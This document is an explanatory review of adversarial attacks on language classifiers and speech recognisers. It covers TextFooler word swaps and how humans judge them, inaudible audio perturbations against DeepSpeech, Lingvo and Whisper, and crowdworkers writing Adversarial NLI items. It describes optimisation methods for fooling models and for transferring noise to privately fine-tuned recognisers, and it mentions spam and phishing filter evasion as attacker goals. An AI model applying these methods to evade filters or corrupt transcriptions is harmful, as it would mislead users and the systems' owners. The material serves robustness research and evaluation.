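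The altered reviews rarely fooled other models. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the full-length reviews that had fooled an LSTM. Xu and colleagues also found that TextFooler's examples transferred poorly, and that the program tends to push a text barely past the boundary between two labels, which differs from one classifier to another. SNLI pairs transferred better, and BERT correctly classified only 59.3% of those that had fooled ESIM.

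Jin and colleagues checked the quality of the altered texts by showing two native English speakers 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered SNLI items, each set mixed with originals. The judges gave the altered and original versions the same label in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for SNLI. They rated the grammar of the altered reviews at 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. The altered reviews scored 0.91 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where "similar" counts as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0.

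Only two judges read the film-review sentences, which had fooled an LSTM. Fooling BERT was harder and took slightly more changes. Morris and colleagues also object to asking whether two sentences are "similar", because people tend to say yes when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meaning differs.

### Why a word's neighbours include antonyms

Word embeddings give "beautifully" and "terribly" similar numbers because the two words appear in similar contexts, such as before "written" and "acted". TextFooler uses an embedding that researchers had adjusted with lists of known synonyms and antonyms, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. This adjustment misses some pairs.

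Morris and colleagues published ten randomly chosen attacks on film-review sentences. In one, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. In another, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and the label went from negative to positive. BERT's new labels are not really mistakes, since the substitutions changed the opinions the sentences express.

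Other replacements fail because the embedding gives each spelling a single vector, regardless of the word's meaning in the sentence. For example, "Some clever bits" became "some clever smithereens". Jin and colleagues found that "One man shows the ransom money" became "One man testify the ransom money", since showing and testifying can both mean giving evidence. Some replacements are wrong only for a particular task, such as SNLI, where "a kid is running" does not entail "a girl is running".

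Other attacks get their candidates elsewhere and run into related problems. PWWS uses synonyms from WordNet, which often match a different sense of the word than the one intended. BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, hide a word and use BERT to predict what could fill the gap. The predicted words fit the sentence but can change its meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit most of the same gaps.

### Success under tighter rules

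Morris and colleagues asked ten crowdworkers per item whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's altered texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". The researchers then looked for similarity thresholds at which people would agree on average. They raised the minimum similarity between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9 and required a similarity of 0.98 between sentences, measured with a different encoder. They also added a grammar checker. (Jin and colleagues' paper gives the original word threshold as 0.7, but both Morris and colleagues and a later team report 0.5.)

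| Texts | Success, original rules | Success, tighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold lowered the success rate the most. Without it, success on the single sentences went back up to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker. The stricter rules did produce better examples, raising the average rating for preserved meaning on these sentences from 3.37 to 4.18.

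The tighter rules also rejected some valid substitutions. TextFooler had succeeded on nine of the ten randomly picked sentences under its original rules, but only one under the tighter rules. One of the eight lost successes was a review that called a film "passable". Changing this word to "presentable" had switched BERT's answer from negative, with 99.1% confidence, to positive, with 86.6%. Few readers would think the reviewer's opinion had changed that much. The 10.6% success rate is for a search limited to very cautious changes, which excludes some valid changes that fool BERT.

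Loose rules had also made TextFooler's search look better than it was. Jin and colleagues reported 95.8% success on SNLI, compared with 70.0% for an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm, but the earlier attack had set a higher word-similarity threshold. When Morris and colleagues compared the two searches under identical rules, the genetic algorithm was slower but did slightly better than TextFooler's search.

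### Rating one substitution at a time

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined the individual word replacements in four attacks on BERT. They took successful attacks on news items and Yelp reviews and showed crowdworkers 100 pairs of old and new words from each attack. They showed other workers 100 replacements with a few words of context on either side. Both groups rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

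| Attack | Average, word alone | Average, in context | Above 5, word alone | Above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% |

PWWS's ratings drop by more than a point when the workers can see the context, as one would expect if WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense. Of the four, BAE has the strictest sentence-similarity check but the lowest ratings. A high score from the Universal Sentence Encoder evidently doesn't guarantee that a sentence has kept its meaning, at least when BERT proposes the replacements.

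In a trial run, many of the workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, so Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit. They also mixed in pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", to catch careless work.

Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every replacement was. If $p$ is the share of valid replacements and $q_i$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, they estimated the share of valid attacks as

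$$V = \sum_i q_i\, p^i.$$

With $p = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance drops to about 6% for two words and just over 1% for three. Averaging over all the attacks gives an estimate that around 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid.

This calculation treats the replacements in a text as independent. If good replacements tend to occur together, the true share is higher. Hauser and colleagues think their figure is more likely too high than too low, partly because a reader who accepts each change separately may still object to several at once. Nobody in their study rated a whole altered text, so they could not check this. Their standard is much stricter than the one behind Jin and colleagues' 92%, which only required a reader to give the same label.

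Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in how TextFooler applies its sentence check. After each replacement, it compares the new version with the previous one rather than the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. When they made it compare with the original and kept the same thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

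Unfamiliar words explain some of BERT's remaining errors. In the news collection, the words TextFooler removed occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, while their replacements occurred a median of 18 times. Hauser and colleagues retrained BERT on texts in which they had replaced words with random neighbours from the embedding. The original TextFooler's success rate then fell to 52.4% on news items and 29.8% on Yelp, and BERT's accuracy on clean text hardly changed.

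Training on TextFooler's successful attacks has been less reliable. It raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% in Jin and colleagues' test, but Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five training runs and found no significant change. They suspect the earlier gain came from chance variation in a single run.

### People attempt the same task

TextFooler's replacements are often poor, and people might find better ones. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to fool RoBERTa, which classified 93.8% of full-length film reviews correctly. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. A web page coloured the words that most affected the model's prediction and showed how its confidence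 changed after every attempt. Each worker had to make at least 15 attempts per review before moving on.

The workers changed the model's label on 48.8% of the 170 reviews, while TextFooler succeeded on 99.4%. The workers had succeeded 86% of the time in a practice round without the rules on meaning and grammar, so the rules made the task much harder for them.

Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews, without knowing who or what had altered them. Of the workers' successes, 58% kept their original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. Multiplying these shares by the success rates suggests that the workers fooled the model without changing the sentiment on about 28% of the reviews, and TextFooler on about 92%. These figures are rough because Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating fell exactly in the middle. Among the successes that kept their sentiment,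 the workers' and TextFooler's did not differ significantly in naturalness.

People needed far fewer queries, an average of 10.9 per success compared with TextFooler's 515. The figure for people leaves out the queries that the web page used to colour the words. Asking a person for hundreds of attempts would be impractical, so we can't tell how well the workers would have done with as many queries as TextFooler.

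TextFooler's 93% and Hauser and colleagues' 4% can both be true, as one of the reviews shows. The reviewer calls the film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". The sentence now gives the opposite opinion, but the rest of the review is still clearly negative, and the raters gave it the lowest possible score for sentiment. The attack is invalid by Hauser and colleagues' standard, but valid if the standard is whether "negative" is still the correct label, which makes RoBERTa's answer of "positive" an error.

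### A larger study of labels and naturalness

Most human checks published with attacks had involved fewer than ten people. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. They ran nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using film and business reviews. Participants labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Five of the attacks are listed below; FGA is a faster version of the genetic algorithm.

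| Texts | Given the correct label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Participants gave TextFooler's texts the correct label almost as often as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study covered nine attacks and showed each participant five altered texts, so each attack received only about 210 of these judgements, and the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points. Still, the result fits the 92% and 93% from the earlier checks. By this measure, most of TextFooler's successes are real errors by the classifier.

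BAE's texts were among the least likely to arouse suspicion, but people gave them the correct label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance. BERT had filled the gaps with words that read naturally but often reversed the opinion. A test that measured only naturalness would rank BAE above TextFooler, even though nearly half of BAE's apparent successes may be sentences that the classifier labelled correctly.

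The 61.5% for TextFooler probably overstates how suspicious an ordinary reader would be. Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants beforehand that a program might have replaced some words, and half the texts in that part of the survey were altered. Suspicion also rises with the number of words changed. Xu and colleagues' raters found TextFooler's texts slightly more fluent than the originals, but in that test the attack changed fewer words and lowered the classifier's accuracy only to about 74%.

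Automatic checks can't yet replace these judgements. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people reported new errors in 40.6%. People's reports are not fully consistent either. They were less likely to call a text computer-altered if they had noticed a grammar mistake in it, perhaps because they expect human writers to make such mistakes.

### Counting only valid successes

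Human judgements can greatly change the results of an attack. In the earlier example, a classifier gets 180 of 200 sentences right and a search flips 90 of them, for a success rate of 50% and an accuracy under attack of 45%. Suppose the search flipped those 90 by replacing words, and people decide that 30 of the altered sentences no longer have the original meaning. The success rate then falls to 60 out of 180, or 33%. The 30 rejected sentences count as correct again, so accuracy under attack rises to 120 out of 200, or 60%.

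In general, if $A$ is the clean accuracy, $s$ the success rate and $v$ the share of successes that people accept, the corrected accuracy is

$$A_{\text{valid}} = A\,(1 - s v).$$

The corrected figure may be too favourable to the classifier. The search stopped at the first flip it found, so it might have found a valid flip for some of the 30 rejected sentences if it had continued.

The same correction gives very different results for BERT on film-review sentences, depending on what counts as valid.

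| What counts as a success | Success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any flip within TextFooler's rules | 86.6% | 11.5% |
| People still give the same label (92% of flips) | 80% | 17% |
| Flips found under Morris and colleagues' tighter rules | 10.6% | 77% |
| Every replacement preserves the meaning (4% of flips) | 3% | 83% |

These comparisons are rough, because the 92% comes from sentences that fooled an LSTM and the 4% comes from news items and Yelp reviews. But no plausible adjustment would close the gap between 17% and 83%. Whether BERT is robust to synonyms depends on whether a valid change must preserve the meaning or only the label.

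If an altered text keeps its original label, it can show that a sentiment classifier's answer is wrong, but not that the classifier would fail on sentences people might write. A real review is unlikely to contain "terribly jointed portrayals" or to have odd near-synonyms for a sixth of its words. The experiments also used only BERT and its close relatives from 2018 and 2019, or older kinds of network, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the larger language models that people now use as classifiers.

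### Readers who don't mind awkward wording

Naturalness matters less when someone is trying to get past a filter. A spammer needs the message to reach an inbox and the offer to remain clear. If "excellent prices" becomes "splendid tariffs", some recipients will be put off, but a sender who can reach millions of people for almost nothing may not care. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who shares an illegal copy of a document, altered to avoid detection. The readers know about the changes and don't object as long as they can follow the text.

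Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that style matters in some attacks. A phishing e-mail that pretends to come from a bank has to read like the bank's own messages, and a false news story has to look as though a journalist wrote it. They conclude that researchers should state what kind of attacker they assume and choose their criteria to match.

The direction of the label change can also matter. When Jin and colleagues attacked a fake news detector based on BERT, its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%, a figure that combines errors in both directions. They found it easy to make the detector call a real article fake but much harder to make it call a fake article real, which is what someone spreading false stories would need.

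An attacker who doesn't care about style still has to preserve the text's purpose. If a program gets an abusive comment past a filter by replacing the insult with a compliment, the filter has made no mistake, because the comment is no longer abusive.

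## Small changes to sound in speech recognition

TextFooler must replace whole words, but a recording can be changed by amounts too small to hear. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) added quiet noise to speech recordings and made a speech recogniser transcribe them as sentences nobody had spoken.

### From a waveform to letters

A digital recording is a list of numbers, or samples, that trace the height of a sound wave. Carlini and Wagner worked with 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. They attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text, in the version that Mozilla published. It works in three steps:

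1. A fixed calculation cuts the recording into 50 frames per second and measures how strong the different frequencies are in each frame.
2. The network reads the frames in order. For each one it gives a probability to every letter, to the space, and to a blank symbol, written ε, which stands for no letter.
3. A decoder turns these probabilities into text.

People pronounce fewer than 50 letters a second, so most frames repeat the previous letter or are blank (ε). To turn frames into text, a program merges adjacent identical symbols and then deletes the blanks. In Carlini and Wagner's example, "a a b ε ε b" becomes "a b ε b" and then "a b b". Without the blanks between them, the two b's would have merged into one.

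Many sequences reduce to the same text, and the training data doesn't show where in a recording each letter begins. DeepSpeech's training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), therefore adds up the probabilities of all of them. Let $y^i_k$ be the probability of symbol $k$ in frame $i$. The probability of a phrase $p$ is a sum over every sequence $\pi$ that reduces to it:

$$\Pr(p) = \sum_{\pi \to p}\ \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}, \qquad \text{CTC loss} = -\log \Pr(p).$$

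The loss is close to zero when the network is nearly certain of the phrase, and it grows as the phrase becomes less likely.

Suppose a clip has only two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank, ε, 0.6. Three sequences reduce to "a": "a a" (0.16), "a ε" (0.24) and "ε a" (0.24). Their probabilities add up to 0.64, so the loss for "a" is about 0.45. But the most likely single sequence is "ε ε" (0.36), so a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame, would output an empty text. A beam-search decoder, which follows many sequences and combines those that give the same text, would output "a".

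### Searching for a quiet change

Write $x$ for the recording, $\delta$ for the added sound and $t$ for the phrase the attacker has chosen. Carlini and Wagner measured the loudness of $\delta$ by comparing its highest peak with the recording's, in decibels:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}.$$

They wanted the quietest $\delta$ for which DeepSpeech outputs exactly $t$. They couldn't search for that directly, because an output either equals the phrase or doesn't, and a program can't tell from this whether it is getting closer. So they replaced the requirement with the CTC loss:

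$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\text{CTC loss}(x+\delta,\,t) \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \text{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau.$$

The first term keeps the added sound quiet, the second moves the transcription closer to the phrase, and $c$ sets the balance between them. Each time the search succeeded, they lowered the limit $\tau$ and searched again, until they found no solution.

This works because sound is close to continuous. The loss changes smoothly with each sample, so a program with white-box access can calculate the gradient, which shows which way to nudge each sample to make the target phrase more likely. A slightly altered recording is still playable, whereas a small change to the numbers that represent a word seldom gives another word.

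Changing every pixel of an image once in the gradient's direction often produces an adversarial example, but one big step was not enough for DeepSpeech because the loss soon stopped falling. Carlini and Wagner instead took up to 5,000 small steps, which required about an hour per clip on one graphics processor.

### 1,000 clips and phrases

Carlini and Wagner used the first 100 test clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded sentences, and picked ten wrong phrases at random for each. The search succeeded for all 1,000 pairs, counting only exact matches. On average, the added sound was at −31 dB relative to the recording, which means its peak was about 2.8% of the recording's ($10^{-31/20} \approx 0.028$). They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The level varied widely, with a 95% interval from −45 dB to −15 dB,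 or 0.6% to 18% of the recording's peak.

A second loss then produced quieter changes. The CTC loss keeps falling as any letter becomes more certain, even one that is already right. If the output is "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", only the X has to change, but minimizing the CTC loss also makes the A more certain. The second loss drops to zero in a frame once the wanted symbol is more likely than any other. It also gives each frame its own weight $c_i$, so that one difficult letter doesn't make the whole change louder. This lowered the average loudness of the change to −38 dB relative to the original sound, about 1.3% of its peak amplitude.

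The second loss assumes a greedy decoder. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original sentence but not an exact match.

| Task | Average loudness of the added sound | Share of the recording's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Any phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Any phrase, second loss, greedy decoder only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| A phrase with 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB | 13% |
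| Classical music transcribed as a phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech transcribed as silence | below −45 dB | below 0.6% |

The easiest target was silence, where the model transcribed no speech. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings were easier to alter, since the attack can silence the sounds it doesn't need and keep the rest, while in a short recording it has to create new letters.

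The attack has several limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It needs full access to the model. The altered recordings stopped working when a loudspeaker played them and a microphone recorded them again. Random noise too weak to affect the transcription of normal speech also removed the false phrase. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that survived such noise, but the added sound became about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. For examples that survived MP3 compression, the increase was about 15 dB. They ran no listening test, and only invited readers to play the recordings and judge for themselves.

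### What listeners heard

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran that listening test and found that most people could hear the noise. They also had a better way to hide it. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. Instead of limiting the peak of the added sound, Qin and colleagues calculated from the original recording how loud a sound could be at each frequency and moment without a listener noticing. If $\theta_x(k)$ is this threshold in frequency band $k$ and $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the added sound there, the search pays a penalty proportional to

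$$\sum_k \max\{p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\ 0\}.$$

Sound below the threshold costs nothing, so the search can put fairly strong noise wherever the speech covers it.

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a Google speech recogniser, with 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Each clip got one target sentence of about the same length, and all 1,000 attacks succeeded. About 25 people then answered each of three questions about a sample of the clips. They wore headphones and could replay the clips as often as they liked. For comparison, the researchers made a second set of examples with Carlini and Wagner's method.

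| Question | Unaltered clips | Masked noise | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two is the original? (correct) | 50% by guessing | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The 85% figure comes from playing the same clip twice. Listeners didn't report significantly more noise in the masked examples than in unaltered speech when they heard only one clip, but they could sometimes tell a masked example from the original when they compared the two.

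Qin and colleagues also tried to make examples that would survive being played in a room. A simulator calculated how a recording would sound with the echoes of a given room, and the search looked for a $\delta$ that worked on average over many such rooms $r$:

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\,\text{loss}\big(f(r(x+\delta)),\,t\big)\big].$$

In 100 simulated rooms not used in the search, neither the earlier masking examples nor those made with Carlini and Wagner's method ever produced the target sentence. The new examples produced the exact sentence 63% of the time. In the same rooms, Lingvo transcribed only 31% of unaltered speech clips without an error.

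Listeners could now hear the noise, though, and reported it every time they judged one of these clips. Qin and colleagues then managed to mask the noise better in 81% of the examples. These still worked about half the time, but listeners reported noise in 83% of them, compared with 6% for unaltered clips. They didn't test any examples in a real room. They mention other researchers' examples that did work when actually played aloud, but these used phrases of two or three words and often much louder noise.

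### Random noise against Whisper

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, copes far better with ordinary noise than earlier systems. OpenAI trained its multilingual versions on about 680,000 hours of recordings. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether Whisper also copes with noise optimised to cause errors.

They scored transcriptions by word error rate (WER). If a transcription of an $N$-word sentence has $S$ wrong words, $D$ missing words and $I$ extra words, then

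$$\text{WER} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

Word error rate (WER) can exceed 100% when a model adds words that were not spoken. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives an example in which the large version of Whisper transcribes the ten-word sentence "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home". With random noise, Whisper transcribed "roaming" as "blooming", a WER of 10%. With optimised noise, it produced a passage about the Olympics and "watching people", a WER of 250%.

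Olivier and Raj's main attack repeatedly adjusts the noise to make the correct transcription less likely, with no target phrase, and scales the noise back whenever it is too loud. They report loudness as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the overall strength of the speech and the noise instead of their peaks. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at 40 dB the noise has a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. The table gives WER on 75 LibriSpeech clips. SpeechBrain's model is a conventional recogniser trained on LibriSpeech alone.

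| Model | Unaltered | Random noise, 0 dB | Optimised noise, 40 dB | Optimised noise, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

Whisper large makes about as many errors with optimised noise at 40 dB as with random noise of 100 times the amplitude. Whisper small is the closest match to SpeechBrain, with roughly similar size and accuracy on unaltered clips. Its WER is 37 points lower than SpeechBrain's with random noise, but the two are level with optimised noise at 35 dB. Whisper's huge training set therefore seems to have helped with random noise but not with optimised noise. Larger Whisper models do better with both.

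Olivier and Raj also added noise to clips to make Whisper transcribe a fixed target sentence. This worked on 9 to 17 of 17 clips, depending on the version of Whisper. These rates are not a fair comparison of how well the versions resist the attack, because the noise was much louder for the large model than for the small English-only ones.

### Accents, echoes and background noise

A recogniser in daily use is more likely to be used with a strong accent or in an echoing room than with artificial white noise. In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested many models under 114 conditions, including both ordinary disturbance and optimised noise. They recorded how many points each condition added to a model's WER. For ordinary disturbance only, they then adjusted the figures by an automatic estimate of how bad the audio sounds, so that errors on easy audio count for more.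 One can therefore compare models within a column of the table below, but can't compare the last two columns, which cover optimised noise, with the others.

| Model | Accents | Background noise | Echo and room acoustics | Average, all ordinary conditions | Noise optimised per clip | One noise for all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 11.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
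| Nvidia Parakeet 1.1B | 11.6 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Nvidia Canary 1B | 13.9 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 60.6 | 19.0 | 37.3 | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Whisper performs best of these models in ordinary conditions, and wav2vec 2.0, an older design, performs by far the worst. But when the noise is optimised for each clip, wav2vec 2.0's performance drops the least. A developer who chose a model by its worst-case score would therefore pick the one that handles accents worst. The reversal may be partly due to the attack method, since a network will look robust if the search for damaging noise works poorly on it.

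The accent figures are also harder to interpret than the others. Shah and colleagues tested noise and echo by adding them to the same recordings, but they tested accents by comparing audiobook readings with accented speech from different people reading different sentences. Some of the difference may therefore come from microphones or vocabulary rather than accent.

Ordinary variation in speech can still raise error rates more than an attack does. Canary, which topped a widely used public ranking of speech recognisers at the time, had a word error rate 205 points higher on accented Spanish than on Spanish audiobooks. An attack that optimised noise for each clip added 84 points.

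Most of the attacks described so far calculate new noise for each recording, so the attacker needs the recording in advance. The last column shows the effect of a more practical attack, which uses a single noise meant to work on any recording. In Shah and colleagues' tests, this raised WER by only 6 to 17 points for these four models. Olivier and Raj aimed a single noise at the part of Whisper that detects which language someone is speaking. This raised WER by 20 to 40 points because Whisper then tried to transcribe the speech as Serbian.

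### Whether the noise works on other models

Someone without access to a model's parameters can make adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they transfer. Carlini and Wagner left open whether this would work for sound, and the first results were mostly negative. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) reports that none of more than 17,000 examples made for one DeepSpeech model worked on any of nine others. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) reports some transfer between models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The conditions were very favourable, because the target was the model's own second choice for the transcription, which was almost the same as the original sentence. Quiet examples transferred 6.5% of the time and louder ones 40%.

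Newer models turned out to be more alike. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) studied recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech and then from transcribed recordings. They made 85 examples using two such models and used a third to decide when to stop. They then tested the examples on twelve other models. The added noise had about 3% of the speech's amplitude.

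| Recognisers tested | Words of the target sentence produced | Words of the true sentence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Six that learned from the same kind of unlabelled speech | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two that learned from other unlabelled speech | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without this first stage | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The middle column is one minus the word error rate (WER) against the target sentence, so 50% means that about half the words matched the target, not that half the attacks succeeded. When Olivier and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 without first pretraining it on unlabelled speech, breaking examples hardly transferred between it and the pretrained versions. They suggest that this pretraining leads different models to rely on the same features of the sound.

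Whisper was trained on transcribed speech and belongs to neither group. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that examples made on wav2vec 2.0 transferred to similar models but not to Whisper small, probably because Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at once. The noise covered only three of those seconds, so Whisper could use the clean speech on either side. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), most attacks made on Whisper small also transferred poorly to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. A new method did transfer to those two models and to other sizes of Whisper. It alters features of the speech and regenerates the sound from them, instead of adding noise to the recording.

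Attacks transfer best from a public model to versions of it that have been trained further. Many organisations train a public recogniser further on their own recordings and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) used four public models, including two versions of Whisper, to make noise. They then tested it on copies that they had trained further on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, without querying those copies while making the noise. Average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the attack still worked on models with up to 1,000 hours of further training. The noise was at least 27 dB weaker than the speech, or at most about 4.5% of its amplitude. Adding such noise to the further training, along with two other measures, reduced the WER under attack to 27.8%.

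### What the results mean for a system in use

A white-box attack shows that a recording very close to the original can make the model fail. How much this matters to the owner of a speech recogniser depends on who could produce that recording and why they would want to. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complain that research on defences usually skips these questions. They ask anyone who claims to improve security to say what an attacker wants, knows and can change, preferably with a real system in mind.

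They mainly object to the rule that a change must be too small to notice. They looked for a real product where an attacker would need this and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for instance, can crop the picture to avoid automatic detection. Similarly, someone who wants the automatic captions on an uploaded recording to be wrong has no obvious reason to hide the noise from listeners. Qin and colleagues put much of their effort into hiding the noise, which such a person wouldn't need.

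Gilmer and colleagues also point out that an attacker may not need to change anything. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Lingvo made at least one mistake in 41% of the unaltered LibriSpeech clips, so an attacker who would accept any error could have found one without altering the audio. Carlini and Wagner's targeted examples show more than a normal error rate does, because they make the model produce a particular false sentence, which the test set attack can't do.

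A defence can therefore make a system worse overall. Olivier and Raj protected Whisper's base version by adding random noise to every recording before transcription, which drowns out some of the optimised noise. At 35 dB this cut the WER under attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but it raised the WER on unaltered recordings from 3.4% to 9.6%. If a share $q$ of all recordings contains an attack, the defence lowers the total number of errors only when

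$$9.6(1-q) + 35.6q < 3.4(1-q) + 90.3q,$$

which means that $q$ has to be above about 10%. Few transcription services are likely to face attacks that often, although one harmful false transcription could cost more than many small mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for an image classifier, where the threshold was 7.1%.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this argument and had his view printed separately. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on many models. By that standard, Nafez and colleagues' noise is a more serious problem than Carlini and Wagner's because it carries over from a public model to its private copies, even though it can't make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. An attacker would still need the recording in advance and a way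 to submit the altered file directly, because Nafez and colleagues add the noise to the file rather than playing it aloud in a room.

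## People writing examples that a model gets wrong

In the attacks on speech recognisers, a program altered an existing recording. People can also write new inputs, try them on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. This method, called adversarial collection, has produced some of the hardest tests for language models, but scores on these tests are easy to misread.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

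Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowdworkers wrote each item against a live model:

1. The writer sees a premise of several sentences and a target label, such as "contradiction".
2. The writer makes up a hypothesis that fits the label. The model responds at once, and the writer sees the probability it gave to each label.
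3. If the model chose the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it chose another label, the writer explains what they think went wrong.
4. Two other people check the label, and a third decides if they disagree. The writer earns a bonus for a confirmed error.

One premise defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer, aiming for a contradiction, wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model predicted "entailment". Two checkers agreed with the writer, and a third thought the pair was neutral.

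After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and had the writers try to fool it. In rounds 2 and 3, they used several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each turn so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| Round | Model attacked | Premises from | Training items | Test items | Hypotheses that caused a confirmed error |
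|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, trained on round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, trained on rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

The training items include hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, but the test items are all confirmed errors. The checkers confirmed only 62% of the model's apparent errors in round 1 and about half in the later rounds.

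The next table gives accuracy at release. The three labels are equally common in the tests, so guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| BERT | the above, a fact-checking set and all three rounds | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
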